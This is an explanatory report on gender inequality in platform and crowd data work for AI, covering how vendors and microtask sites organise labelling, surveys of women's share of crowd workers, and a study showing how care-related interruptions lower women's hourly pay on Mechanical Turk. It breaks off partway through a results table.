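# Platform and crowd work as a source of gender inequality in the AI workforce

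## How AI companies obtain data work through platforms

Data work is the labour of producing, labelling, rating and checking the examples that AI systems learn from, and people do a large share of it. It includes content moderation, which is screening posts for violent or abusive material, and data annotation, which is adding labels, ratings or corrections to existing data. AI developers often buy data work from intermediaries instead of hiring the workers themselves. Many of these intermediaries are online platforms that engage people by the task or project. This arrangement can affect women and men differently, depending on how a platform prices short tasks, what it shows clients about workers, and how much notice it gives before work starts or stops.

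Platform work is any paid work that a digital platform organises or brokers, including driving and delivery. Crowd work is the online part of it in which clients offer tasks to a large pool of people instead of to one chosen employee. The best-known crowd work platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in late 2005 and at one time had more than 500,000 sign-ups, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), an essay by a former worker on the site. The platform closed on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *FAQs*, 2026). The best measurements of women's and men's pay in crowd work cover this platform from 2015 to 2017, before large language models changed what AI developers buy.

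Demand has since moved towards expert AI training, which is data work that requires professional or academic knowledge. Developers pay professionals to write down what a good financial analysis or advertisement looks like, because a computer can't test these the way it can test whether code runs. Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells this kind of data, plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

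### From the developer to the worker and back

A developer that wants people to grade a chatbot's conversations for tone and instruction-following can order the work from a vendor, a company that sells training data, and the vendor finds the people. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train their own replacements, follows one such worker under the pseudonym Katya. She was a freelance journalist who moved into content marketing, lost that work to AI, and then graded chatbot conversations for the vendor Mercor.

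Mercor and Outlier screen applicants before giving them paid work. One job seeker followed a LinkedIn post advertising copywriting at $45 an hour or more to a Mercor page, which asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI called Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the tab. Some weeks later, still out of work, she did the interview, and Mercor later sent her an offer. It required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Other vendors put more weight on tests. Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* describe a general sign-up that takes 30 to 90 minutes and includes skill screenings and an identity check. Workers must then read each project's guidelines and complete its assessment tasks before starting paid tasks.

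Vendors then allocate the work. Katya first joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours. Managers called the customer only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. The grading job came as a separate offer, with an onboarding call 45 minutes after signing, at half past six on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Mercor also limits hours. Its glossary defines a weekly cap as the most time a person may work, and be paid for, on a project.

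Finished work usually goes to other workers before it reaches the developer. On Katya's first project, other workers reviewed the data. Outlier has contributors review one another's tasks, and Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* reports a pilot that lets people ask for more context on their feedback.

Whether pay depends on acceptance of the work varies by contract. Under Mercor's contract rules, an hourly contract pays for tracked time regardless of quality, but a weekly review can remove hours that look idle or unrelated to the work, and workers who do poor work may lose later projects. A deliverable-based contract has no hourly minimum and pays only after every assigned item is approved, so a worker who completes only part of the set receives nothing.

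The developer pays the vendor, which then pays the worker. Mercor pays its contractors weekly, and Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that they receive 60 to 70 per cent of its gross revenue. The graded conversations go back to the developer, which uses them to train or test its model.

### Four ways of buying the work

AI companies commonly obtain data work through vendor-run platforms, open microtask platforms, freelance marketplaces and outsourcing firms. These arrangements differ in who sets the price, whether the client knows who is doing the work, and the worker's legal status. All three differences could contribute to a gap between women and men.

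Mechanical Turk was an open microtask platform. Clients, called requesters, divided a project into microtasks that often took seconds or minutes, and set a reward for each. *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a project to categorise 10,000 images, which becomes 10,000 separate tasks that hundreds of people can work on at once. Requesters could also have several people label the same image and compare their answers. The reward was a piece rate, a fixed payment for each accepted task however long it took.

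Workers saw a list of tasks with the reward and time limit for each, and could skip any that did not seem worth doing. Requesters could narrow this list, according to AWS's *Selecting eligible workers*, by requiring a certain number of approved tasks, an approval rate of, say, 95 per cent, a particular location, a pass in a custom test, or the "Masters" status that Amazon gave to high performers identified by its statistical models. If a worker accepted a task but did not finish it within the time limit, it became available to others. The requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject the result, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, and results not reviewed by then were approved automatically.

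Workers whose submissions were rejected lost the reward. Their approval rate also fell, according to *Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs* (2017), a study of Mechanical Turk workers, and requesters used that rate to decide who could take their tasks. A worker with 200 submissions fell below a 95 per cent threshold at the eleventh rejection. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* required requesters to have good cause to reject work, but Amazon took no responsibility for settling disputes. The requester owned the work as soon as it was performed, before any decision about payment. The agreement classed workers as independent contractors, without paid leave, sick pay or insurance.

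Requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk did not ordinarily see workers' names. *MTurk for Online Research* (2018), research ethics guidelines from The College of New Jersey, notes that payments ran through a 14-character code unique to each worker. However, workers who wrote to a requester to query a rejection disclosed their name and email address. The platform's *Sign In or Create an Account* page told clients running surveys that they could find workers by age, gender, education or marital status, so a requester could select women or men without knowing their identities. For ordinary labelling tasks, though, one posted reward applied to everybody who qualified. A pay gap in such tasks is therefore hard to attribute to clients offering women less for the same task, which makes Mechanical Turk useful for isolating other causes.

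On Upwork, a freelance marketplace, clients see much more about the worker. The University of Edinburgh's *How to Help Underserved Populations Thrive With Digital Work* describes how businesses post a job, invite freelancers or collect proposals, and then pick one. According to Upwork's *How to build your freelancer profile*, freelancers must provide a real photograph of their face before they can submit a proposal, with exemptions on religious grounds. They also post an hourly rate, which clients can use to filter searches and which serves as a starting point for negotiation. Upwork deducts a fee from the agreed amount. Individual freelancers work as independent contractors. Most of what they sell is not data work, so findings about Upwork freelancers may not apply to people who label data.

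On vendor-run platforms, workers do not bargain over pay. Remotasks and Outlier both belong to Scale AI, a large data vendor, and Outlier's rates vary by expertise, project complexity and location. Mercor sets pay by role, project requirements, evaluation results and budget, and its help pages rule out renegotiation once work begins. The vendor knows who the worker is from identity documents, a CV and sometimes a video interview, but the AI developer deals with the vendor and usually has no need to know. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid contributors to disclose who the customers are, and some workers do not even know who the vendor is. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites an investigation in which Kenyan labellers on Remotasks were unaware of its link to Scale AI. Workers on all these platforms are independent contractors.

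Outsourcing firms employ data workers, often in offices, and sell their work to AI developers. The firm negotiates with the developer, sets pay and knows who its workers are. Employment is common but not universal. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer* posting offers search-rating work to independent contractors, paid by the task, with estimated earnings of $14 an hour. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report on Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from the German development agency GIZ, finds many data workers on short-term or micro-contracts, often without written terms and outside national labour law because of subcontracting. The American industry also uses layers of contractors. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports median pay of $15 an hour in a 2025 survey of 160 data workers there.

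| Arrangement | Who sets the price | Does the client see who the worker is? | Usual legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microtask platform (Mechanical Turk, until 2026) | The requester, for each task | No, only a code, unless the worker makes contact | Independent contractor |
| Freelance marketplace (Upwork) | Freelancer and client, starting from the freelancer's posted rate | Yes, including a face photograph | Independent contractor |
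| Vendor-run platform (Remotasks, Outlier, Mercor) | The vendor, within the project's budget | The vendor does; the AI developer usually does not | Independent contractor |
| Outsourcing firm | The firm, under its contract with the developer | The firm does; the AI developer usually does not | Often employee, sometimes contractor |

### Pay, security and access to worthwhile work

Pay is the most obvious of three outcomes in which inequality can show up in these arrangements. The useful measure is effective hourly pay, which is money received divided by time spent, with a statement of which time counts. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in Britain, John, whose starting rate was $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. If all his paid hours had earned the full rate, his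 effective pay would have been $15 an hour counting only paid time, and $11.25 an hour counting training as well.

Security is how far a person can rely on the work continuing and on keeping the account that gives access to it. Access to worthwhile work means a real chance of getting tasks that pay well, draw on a person's skills or lead to something better. Work can be good on one outcome and poor on another. Katya enjoyed her first project and thought the money was good, but the project vanished when she was counting on it for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

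### Raw and adjusted pay gaps

The raw gender pay gap is the difference between men's and women's average pay, as a share of men's. The adjusted gap is what remains after a comparison of men and women with similar measured characteristics, such as education, experience or type of task. Take an invented platform with 100 men and 100 women working equal hours, where expert tasks pay $20 an hour and basic tasks pay $10:

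- Men: 80 do expert tasks and 20 do basic tasks, so their average is $18 an hour.
- Women: 40 do expert tasks and 60 do basic tasks, so their average is $14 an hour.

The raw gap is $4 out of $18, or 22 per cent. Adjusting for type of task reduces the gap to zero, because women and men earn the same within each type.

The adjusted gap of zero shows only that the platform doesn't pay women less for the same kind of task. It doesn't explain why only 40 women reached the expert tasks when 80 men did. If women preferred basic tasks, the raw gap may reflect their choices, although constraints may also have shaped those choices. If a screening test or a reviewer unfairly kept women out, adjusting for type of task removes the effect of that unfairness from the result. Pay data also leave out anyone who failed the screening or never applied, and hourly pay doesn't show how many hours each person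 could get.

Adjustment can also mislead in the opposite direction. A pay gap that remains after adjustment does not prove discrimination, because it may come from something the researchers did not measure, such as typing speed or years on the platform. And where women are better qualified than men but earn the same, a gap appears only after adjusting for qualifications.

### When a platform adds to inequality

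A pay gap between women and men on a platform may originate elsewhere. Women who do more of the care at home, or who face lower offers in other jobs, may earn less even on a platform that treats everyone identically. To show that a platform adds to inequality, researchers have to compare its pay gap with the gap that similar women and men would face in the work they would otherwise do. If women would earn 15 per cent less than men in that other work and also earn 15 per cent less on the platform, the platform passes on the existing gap. If they earn 20 per cent less on the platform, it adds five percentage points, and if they earn 10 per cent less, it narrows the gap.

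Researchers can rarely observe how the same workers would have fared under other arrangements, so the more persuasive evidence comes from cases where a platform changes its rules while the people stay the same. Mercor's contract rules allow a project to switch between hourly and task-based pay partway through. If women's effective hourly pay fell relative to men's after a switch to task pay, but not on similar projects that kept hourly pay, the payment rule would be a likely cause. Hiding photographs on a freelance marketplace would allow a similar test of hiring. An experiment with matched profiles that differ only in gender can show that clients on a site discriminate, but to show that the platform makes discrimination worse, researchers would need to compare it with hiring elsewhere or with a version of the site that conceals gender.

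For some people, the alternative to platform work is no paid work at all. Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015 because illness kept her at home, and she recalls that the work was marketed to single parents and carers, among others. A platform can raise such a worker's income and still pay her less than the men on the same site. It can also pay everyone badly because many of its workers have no other options, which is harmful but not in itself a gender gap.

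The same caution applies to rules that are identical for everyone. When Mercor pauses a project, everyone on it is affected. This creates gender inequality if women are more often on the projects that stop, or lose more when a project stops. An onboarding call on a Sunday evening at 45 minutes' notice is harder to join for whoever is looking after the children. TELUS Digital admits only one member of a household to its rating programme. Whether women lose work because of this rule depends on which partner signs up first, so measuring its effect would require data on couples as well as individual accounts.

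## Which women enter crowd work, and which do not

Women's share of crowd workers ranges from about one in five in developing countries to more than half in the Philippines and, on some platforms, in the United States. Most of these figures come from workers who chose to fill in a paid questionnaire, and how researchers found them affects the percentage.

### Women's share by country and platform

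The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, has run two international surveys of crowd workers. The first, in late 2015, covered Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower, a microtask platform aimed at programmers who need training data. The second, between February and May 2017, added Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific, and produced 2,350 usable responses from 75 countries. *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg, 2018) reports that women made up one in three respondents in 2017 and one in five in developing countries. *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (World Economic Forum, 2020) puts women at 45 per cent of the respondents in the Global North. Among American workers on Mechanical Turk, 48 per cent were women in 2015, but women's share was lower in the 2017 sample. Most Indian workers on the platform were men in both years.

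Women made up one in three respondents to the ILO survey, but this is not an estimate of their share of crowd workers worldwide. The ILO team had no list of crowd workers from which to draw a random sample, so it posted the survey as a paid task, first come, first served. Each platform supplied between 355 and 556 responses, regardless of its size. On Mechanical Turk, the team sought extra Indian workers, who made up 52 per cent of that platform's respondents but only about 18 per cent of its workforce. Most of them were men, which lowered women's share of the whole sample. Clickworker and Prolific had roughly equal numbers of women and men, so women's share would have been higher if the survey had included more workers from those platforms.

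Comparing countries on a single platform avoids part of this problem. Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*, sought 900 responses from CrowdFlower workers in each of ten countries in late 2016, and 900 more in mid-2017. Women made up 52 per cent of respondents in the Philippines in the first round and 55 per cent in the second. They were also the majority in the United States, while in most of the other countries more than 60 per cent of workers were men. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, cite a figure of over 60 per cent for women's share of American annotators, well above the ILO's result for Mechanical Turk, so the measured share can differ by platform even within one country.

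Figures from freelance marketplaces mostly cover work other than data work. For the World Bank note *Decoding Gender Disparities in Online Gig Work*, Singhal and Nigatu (2024) collected about 19,000 profiles from a large English-language marketplace in July 2023 and inferred gender mainly from names. Women made up 39.5 per cent of the sample. The researchers took only top-ranked profiles, in similar numbers, from each of ten categories, including human resources, where women are common, and AI services, where they are scarcer. The result depends on those choices, although they report that it matches other estimates for the platform.

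Newer figures for Latin America come from an ILO survey of 1,153 people on seven online platforms, including Mechanical Turk and Upwork, between December 2023 and March 2024. Women were 43.6 per cent of respondents, according to *As mulheres na economia das plataformas* (2026), published by the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB) with the ILO and UN Women. SEGIB advises treating the survey as a case study. It also cites an estimate that 8.3 million people in the region work through online platforms, of whom 2.8 million, or about 34 per cent, are women. The two figures may not cover quite the same work, but the ten-point gap is a good reason not to use a volunteer sample to estimate women's share of the workforce.

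Few recent figures cover data work alone. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), 484 of 636 respondents were men, so at most 24 per cent were women. In *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), a study in Bangladesh, 4 of the 15 annotators were women. Mushro's *From Double to Triple Burden* (2025) includes an exploratory survey of 30 Latin American annotators. Both of these samples are too small to estimate women's share of data workers in any country.

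| Workers surveyed | Date | Women's share | How the sample came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, United States (Berg) | 2015 | 48% | Volunteers answering a paid task |
| Five microtask platforms, 75 countries (Berg) | 2017 | About 33% | Volunteers, in similar numbers per platform |
| Developing countries in the same survey (Berg) | 2017 | About 20% | As above |
| CrowdFlower, Philippines (Posch and colleagues) | 2016 and 2017 | 52%, then 55% | Volunteers, fixed quota per country, in English |
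| CrowdFlower, Spain (Posch and colleagues) | 2016 and 2017 | 30%, then 35% | As above |
| Freelance marketplace, worldwide (Singhal and Nigatu) | July 2023 | 39.5% | Top-ranked profiles, similar numbers per category |
| Seven online platforms, Latin America (SEGIB) | 2023–24 | 43.6% | Volunteers |
| Data workers, Egypt (*Data Work in Egypt*) | Published 2026 | At most 24% | Survey of data workers |

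### Why the share varies

Studies of Mechanical Turk from around 2010 found that most of its American workers were women and most of its Indian workers were men. The researcher Panos Ipeirotis suggested that many Americans on the site were stay-at-home parents or people short of work, who are more likely to be women, whereas Indian workers more often relied on it as their main income. If this explanation applied generally, rich countries would have more women on these platforms and poorer countries more men. Posch and colleagues tested this on CrowdFlower and found no such general pattern. Germany and Spain had mostly male workforces, and the Philippines, among the poorest countries in the study, had a female majority.

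The Latin American survey also counts against the idea that women do this work to top up a husband's wage. More women than men there used online platforms as their main source of income, and 45 per cent of the women had no other paid work.

It remains hard to explain why so many Filipino women do online work. Singhal and Nigatu also found many of them on the freelance marketplace, mainly in administrative support. Women with office experience may move into online work more easily, but neither study tests this.

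Some women enter crowd work because they have care duties at home. In the ILO's 2017 survey, 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men said their main reason for doing crowd work was that they could only work from home. Among Indian workers on Mechanical Turk, the figures were 21 and 10 per cent. Before starting crowd work, 30 per cent of women had been caring for children or for a disabled or elderly adult, three times the share of men. One American worker on Prolific looked after their mother to keep her out of a nursing home. However, a quarter of all workers who could only work from home gave health problems as the reason.

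To do crowd work, a woman needs a device, an internet connection and usually some English. SEGIB lists women's poorer access to devices and connectivity among the barriers in Latin America. In an ILO survey, 93 per cent of the people who got online work there lived in urban areas, and over half had a university degree.

Language may be a bigger barrier for women than for men, even within this group. In the Latin American survey, 13.2 per cent of the women had a good command of English, against 22 per cent of the men, although the women were more likely to have a degree. Of the women, 12.7 per cent said they lacked the qualifications for the jobs on offer, compared with 7.6 per cent of the men. Some of that difference may reflect confidence, because respondents assessed their own skills. Language probably affects entry more than these figures show, since women who speak no English are less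 likely to have joined.

The platforms require English more than the work does. In *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings*, Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues (2019) built an Android app that let people in rural India who were new to digital devices and literate mainly in local languages type out handwritten Hindi and Marathi words. They noted that most earlier research had studied workers already comfortable with computers and English.

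Platforms' account rules also affect which women enter crowd work. In 2012 Amazon restricted new Mechanical Turk accounts for people outside the United States. By 2017 two-thirds of the Indian workers in the ILO survey had been doing crowd work for more than three years. The gender balance among them therefore partly reflects who had a computer and had heard of the site before 2012, and Indian women who came online later had little chance of changing it.

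### Permission and secrecy

A woman who has the phone, the language and the time for crowd work may still need her family's permission. *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues, 2022) is a qualitative study of how low-income women in India took up and used a crowd work platform. The women struggled to get permission from family members, received little encouragement, and often worked where they had to hide what they were doing. The work harmed their physical and emotional health, but it also gave them more confidence and more say over their own lives.

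A study of this kind can describe how permission works, but not how many women never start because someone refuses. Two figures give a rough idea of the scale. Karya, an Indian organisation that provides data work and has an interest in promoting it, cites a survey of housewives in Mumbai's slums in which only 42 per cent had permission to work even from home, and fewer still had permission for jobs farther away. Among 1,670 women in and around Kolkata in an experiment on home-based data work, only 36 per cent said they had the final say over whether they took a paid job.

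Families elsewhere can be more supportive. In *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025), crowd workers generally agreed that family and friends respected their work, and one woman said it excused her from family events. Several linked this respect to the money they brought in. But the survey covered only people already doing crowd work, so it missed anyone whose family had forbidden it. The contrast with India may be real, but the survey probably exaggerates it.

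### Do platforms widen access?

The case for platforms is that they remove several obstacles to paid work. On an open microtask site, a woman can work at home while a child sleeps, without a commute or an interview. In Latin America, 44.6 per cent of the women surveyed gave working from home as a central motive, and 21 per cent said platforms let them enter the labour market when they could not get other jobs.

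The Kolkata experiment is the best test of this argument, and it used real data work. In *Bringing Work Home*, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) offered short-term jobs to women who were out of the labour force. The women recorded sentences in Bengali or Hindi and checked the labels on recordings, for about one rupee per task. According to J-PAL's *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India*, the researchers randomly assigned women to six groups. One group could work at home, at any hour, while minding children. Three others worked at home but could not choose their hours, could not mind children while working, or could do neither. A fifth had to work at a neighbourhood office at fixed hours, and a sixth received no offer.

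About 15 per cent of the women offered the office job started work, compared with 48 per cent of those offered the most flexible version. Most of the difference came from being able to work at home and look after children while working, and little came from choosing one's hours. The first job also led some women to take less flexible work. In a second round ten weeks later, women whose first job had been more flexible than the new job were 6 percentage points more likely to accept the new one.

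Because the offers were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that home-based data work brings in women whom an office job would not. It is weaker evidence about commercial platforms, because the researchers approached the women directly with smartphone work in their own languages, so nobody had to find a website in English, pass a qualification test or build up an approval rate. Even so, just over half of the women offered the most flexible job did not start it.

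In Latin America, about 2 per cent of economically active women work through online platforms, compared with 2.5 per cent of all economically active people, so women make up a smaller share of platform workers than of the labour force. Worldwide, the World Bank note puts women at 42 per cent of online gig workers, compared with 31.8 per cent of the traditional labour market, but it reports that they fall short of their usual share in India, Pakistan and Mexico.

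Uma Rani, an ILO economist, argues that women's participation on platforms is much the same as in traditional labour markets, at about one in four workers in the Global South and one in three in the Global North, according to Brave New Europe's *ILO economist*. Her figures are for digital labour platforms, which can also include driving and delivery, where women make up only about one in seven workers in Latin America. That may explain some of the gap between her figures and the World Bank's. In both sets of figures, India gives little support to the idea that opening a platform is enough to bring women in.

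*Thinking beyond Bias* (Mohla, Bagh and Guha, 2024) argues that platform work drives women out of employment because it lacks protections such as parental leave. Platform workers do lack these protections, but the paper's evidence that this drives women out is weak. It cites ILO figures of 15 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men as the shares whose choices were affected by domestic care work, and concludes that crowd work is particularly unattractive to women. But those figures are the shares who took up crowd work because they could only work from home, so if anything they show why some women join.

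The promise of work without an interview applies mostly to open microtask sites such as Mechanical Turk, which has closed. For a woman who hides her work from her family, a video interview like Mercor's is a much bigger obstacle than a list of anonymous tasks.

### Why no census of data workers exists

Counting data workers would require a list of them, and only the platforms and vendors have one. Posch and colleagues noted in 2018 that there were no official labour statistics on crowd work and that platforms seldom released their own figures. Registered accounts would be a poor substitute. In June 2017 Prolific told its subscribers that only some 20,000 of its roughly 70,000 registered participants had logged in during the previous 90 days. Turnover is also high, and one person may hold accounts on several platforms. In Latin America, men do this more often than women, so they have more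 chances to come across a survey posted as a task.

Women who work at home are also harder for researchers to find. For *Gendering Labour Law in the Platform Economy*, James (2024) spent five years interviewing 79 women in Britain who worked through more than 35 platforms. He suggests that platform research has focused more on men partly because drivers and couriers are visible on the street, while women doing remote work are out of sight at home. Women who hide the work from their families must be even harder to reach.

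Some AI developers now publish less about the people who do their data work than they used to. Anthropic reported that the American workers who rated its chatbot's answers for a 2022 study were almost equally divided between women and men. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that the company's later reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 say only that it works with several data work platforms. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which the data company Scale AI commissioned from Oxford Economics, acknowledges that relatively little is known about annotators. Cunyan Ma, a student who has mapped the links between technology companies and data workers, said much the same in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026).

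Official surveys have begun to cover online platform work. Eurofound's *Use of algorithmic management tools, by sociodemographic group* (2026) draws on one such survey, conducted in 15 EU countries, but data workers are only some of the platform workers it covers.

No count exists of women in platform work worldwide, so global totals are calculated by multiplying the estimated number of workers by women's estimated share. James multiplies 163 million online platform workers by a share of just over 40 per cent to get more than 65 million women. The surveys he cites for that share covered the EU, Britain and the United States, where women are relatively numerous among platform workers. Using the ILO's figure of one in three instead gives about 54 million.

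## How interruptions lower women's hourly pay under piece rates

Many women do crowd work because they have to be at home to provide care, and that care also interrupts their work. Under a piece rate, a worker whose tasks take longer because of interruptions earns less per hour, whereas an employee's hourly wage usually stays the same.

The most detailed evidence that interruptions widen the pay gap between women and men comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk. *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market* (Adams-Prassl, 2021) found that women there earned about 20 per cent less per hour than men, although they chose similar tasks and requesters could not see workers' gender. Differences in how women and men spread out their work accounted for about half of the gap.

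### The plug-in logs

Abi Adams-Prassl, an Oxford economist who also publishes as Abigail Adams, used records from CrowdWorkers, a browser plug-in that showed Mechanical Turk workers how much tasks paid per hour. Between 2015 and 2017, the plug-in logged when each user accepted and submitted each task. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), an earlier analysis she co-wrote, used the same logs.

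The logs cover 2,683 workers and about 2.5 million tasks. They do not include gender, so Adams-Prassl inferred it from the first name each worker signed up with. She counted a worker as a woman if the name was at least ten times as common among women as among men in the 1990 US census, and as a man if the reverse was true. This gave her 936 women and 869 men, who had completed about 1.6 million tasks.

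The remaining third of workers, whose tasks paid less on average, had ambiguous names such as Alex, joke names such as "cupcake", or names missing from the census files. Many of the missing names appeared to be South Asian, so the results mostly describe American workers and may not hold for women in India, the platform's other large workforce.

### From task times to hourly pay

For worker *i* and task *j*, Adams-Prassl calculated the hourly wage as:

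wᵢⱼ = PieceRateⱼ ÷ (SubmitTimeᵢⱼ − AcceptTimeᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the wage, PieceRateⱼ is the reward for the task, and the bracketed term is the number of hours between accepting and submitting the task. The measure leaves out unpaid time spent searching or waiting for tasks.

On average, women took 2.25 minutes per task and men took 1.95. A 10-cent task pays $2.67 an hour at the women's average speed and $3.08 at the men's, so the slower worker earns 13 per cent less.

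The study's gap is larger than 13 per cent because Adams-Prassl calculated an hourly wage for each task and averaged those wages, rather than dividing total pay by total time. Suppose two people each complete two 10-cent tasks in a total of four minutes. One spends two minutes on each task, so the average wage is $3 an hour. The other spends one minute on the first task and three on the second, so the tasks pay $6 and $2 an hour, and the quick task raises the average to $4. The gap in task wages therefore depends on how many very fast tasks women and men complete, as well as on their average times.

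Averaged this way, women earned $6.17 an hour and men earned $7.97, a gap of 22 per cent. Most of the analysis uses the logarithm of the wage, which reduces the influence of extreme values and gives a gap of just under 20 per cent.

Averaging over tasks also gives the most weight to the people who did the most tasks. An earlier version of the study, *The Gender Wage Gap on an Online Labour Market* (Adams 2020), also divided each worker's total pay by their total time and counted everybody once, which gave a gap of only about 10 per cent. The 20 per cent figure describes the average task, so the 10 per cent figure is the better guide to how much less the average woman on the platform earned per hour, although the main text of the later versions leaves it out.

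Women earned about $41 a month on the platform and men about $38, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to Adams, the women matched the men's earnings by working longer.

### Similar tasks, slower work

To find out what lay behind the hourly gap, Adams-Prassl estimated this equation:

log wᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Femaleᵢ + ρXᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- log wᵢⱼ is the natural logarithm of the hourly wage. Using logarithms makes the differences proportional.
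- β₀ is a constant, the starting point from which the equation adds or subtracts.
- Femaleᵢ equals 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so β₁ is the gap between women and men who are alike on everything in X.
- Xᵢⱼ is a list of other measured characteristics, called controls, and ρ is the set of numbers showing how each of them relates to the wage.
- εᵢⱼ is whatever the equation does not capture.

With no controls except the calendar quarter, β₁ was −0.202. Adding the reward and type of each task to X barely changed this figure, which would have moved towards zero if women had been choosing worse-paid tasks. Women's tasks paid 10.3 cents on average and men's 10.9 cents, and both groups did a similar mix of transcription, rating, data entry and other work. Men did not have more practice either, as women completed 272 tasks a month and men 257. None of these differences was statistically significant.

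After controlling for reward, task type and experience, Adams-Prassl found that women earned about 16 per cent less per hour than men (β₁ = −0.177, p = 0.027). If there were really no gap, the probability of finding one at least this large by chance would be 2.7 per cent, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

The hourly wage is the reward divided by the time taken, so a wage gap between people doing tasks with the same reward must come from a difference in how long they take. A coefficient of −0.177 implies that women took about 19 per cent longer over similar tasks. Not every study found that women and men chose similar work, however. *The Gender Pay Gap in the Platform Economy* (Abendroth, 2020) cites a finding by Litman and colleagues that women on Mechanical Turk more often picked tasks with lower advertised hourly pay.

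### The cost of an interruption

Adams-Prassl then added details of each person's working pattern to the equation: the length of the break since the previous task, the number of tasks already completed in the same session, whether the task came from the same batch as the one before, whether it overlapped in time with another task, and the hour of the day. She counted a session as over once more than ten minutes passed between tasks. The hour is a poor measure because the plug-in recorded the time at its server rather than the worker's local time.

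With these controls, the estimated gender gap in hourly pay (β₁) shrank from −0.177 to −0.093, a statistically significant fall of 48 per cent (p = 0.029). According to Adams, the length of breaks accounted for 26 per cent of the original gap and position in the session for 22 per cent.

The remaining gap of about 9 per cent was not significant (p = 0.136). The 2021 text mistakenly calls it significant, though the table beside it gives the right p-value. The p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.03, so the remaining gap could have been zero or as large as the one Adams-Prassl started with.

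Interruptions lower the measured hourly wage by slowing the work that follows them. The breaks themselves do not count, because the clock stops when a worker submits a task and starts again when she accepts the next one. Requesters usually posted similar tasks in batches, and the site sent workers straight from one task to the next. People got faster as they worked through a batch, and some described getting into a rhythm. Someone who stopped to settle a child lost that rhythm. She might also come back to find that other workers had finished the batch, and have to start on an unfamiliar kind of task.

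Women took longer breaks between tasks than men and were less likely to complete a long run of them. Adams-Prassl compared each worker's speed at different times, so that differences between fast and slow workers would not explain the result. The same person worked more slowly after a long break and faster deep into a session. Each interruption slowed women and men by about the same amount, so women lost more pay under the piece rate because they had more interruptions.

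Even when workers are compared with themselves, some of the apparent benefit of long sessions may come from easier batches. People tend to stay with a batch that is going well and give up on one that is slow or confusing. So somebody who has reached the hundredth task in a session is likely to be working on an easy batch, and would look fast even if practice had made no difference. Adams-Prassl controlled for the reward and the broad type of task, but these controls don't separate easy batches of images from hard ones.

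### Batch tasks and one-off tasks

If lost rhythm explains the pay gap, the gap should appear in repetitive work but not in one-off tasks. Adams-Prassl classed a task as a batch task if the worker had done at least one other from the same batch and the reward was below 50 cents. She called all the others unit tasks, and many of these one-off tasks were surveys and other research.

Women earned about 16 per cent less than men in batch tasks, but in one-off tasks the gap was under 3 per cent and not significant. Breaks also slowed people down less in one-off tasks.

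This result helps rule out some other explanations. If women were slower because they took more care, or because they left tasks open while doing something else, the gap should also have appeared in one-off tasks. It might even have been larger there, because one-off tasks took nearly seven minutes on average, compared with two for a batch task, which left more time for a pause.

The comparison does not establish that interruptions cause the pay gap. One-off tasks made up only 2 per cent of the total, and the difference between the two gaps narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Workers can also speed up repetitive tasks with tools such as keyboard shortcuts or software they write themselves. If men used these tools more, they would have earned more per hour than women in batches but not in surveys, even without interruptions. The logs do not record which tools people used.

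### Mothers and fathers

The logs record when people stopped working but not why. In December 2017 and January 2018, Adams-Prassl paid plug-in users $2.50 each to answer a survey about their households, health and reasons for working, and matched 711 users' answers to their logs.

Among workers without children, women and men had breaks and sessions of similar length, and the pay gap was not significant. Mothers earned about 29 per cent less per hour than fathers. On average, they completed 80 fewer tasks per session and waited 1.33 minutes longer between tasks. The medians differed less, by 34 tasks and 0.6 minutes.

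Adams also compared parents by the age of their youngest child and found the widest gap where that child was five or under. This is consistent with small children causing most of the interruptions, although the estimates are imprecise. Women's own accounts also support this explanation. A quarter of women, compared with 15 per cent of men, said it was extremely important that a task be easy to do alongside caring. Eight per cent of women, compared with 4 per cent of men, said that family or caring responsibilities very commonly made them abandon tasks.

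The table gives the main estimates from Adams-Prassl. Both columns include controls for reward, task type and experience in the first four rows, but only the second column includes them in the rows for parents and non-parents.

| Tasks or workers compared | β₁ before work pattern controls | β₁ after work pattern controls |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.177 (p = 0.027) | −0.093 (p = 0.136) |
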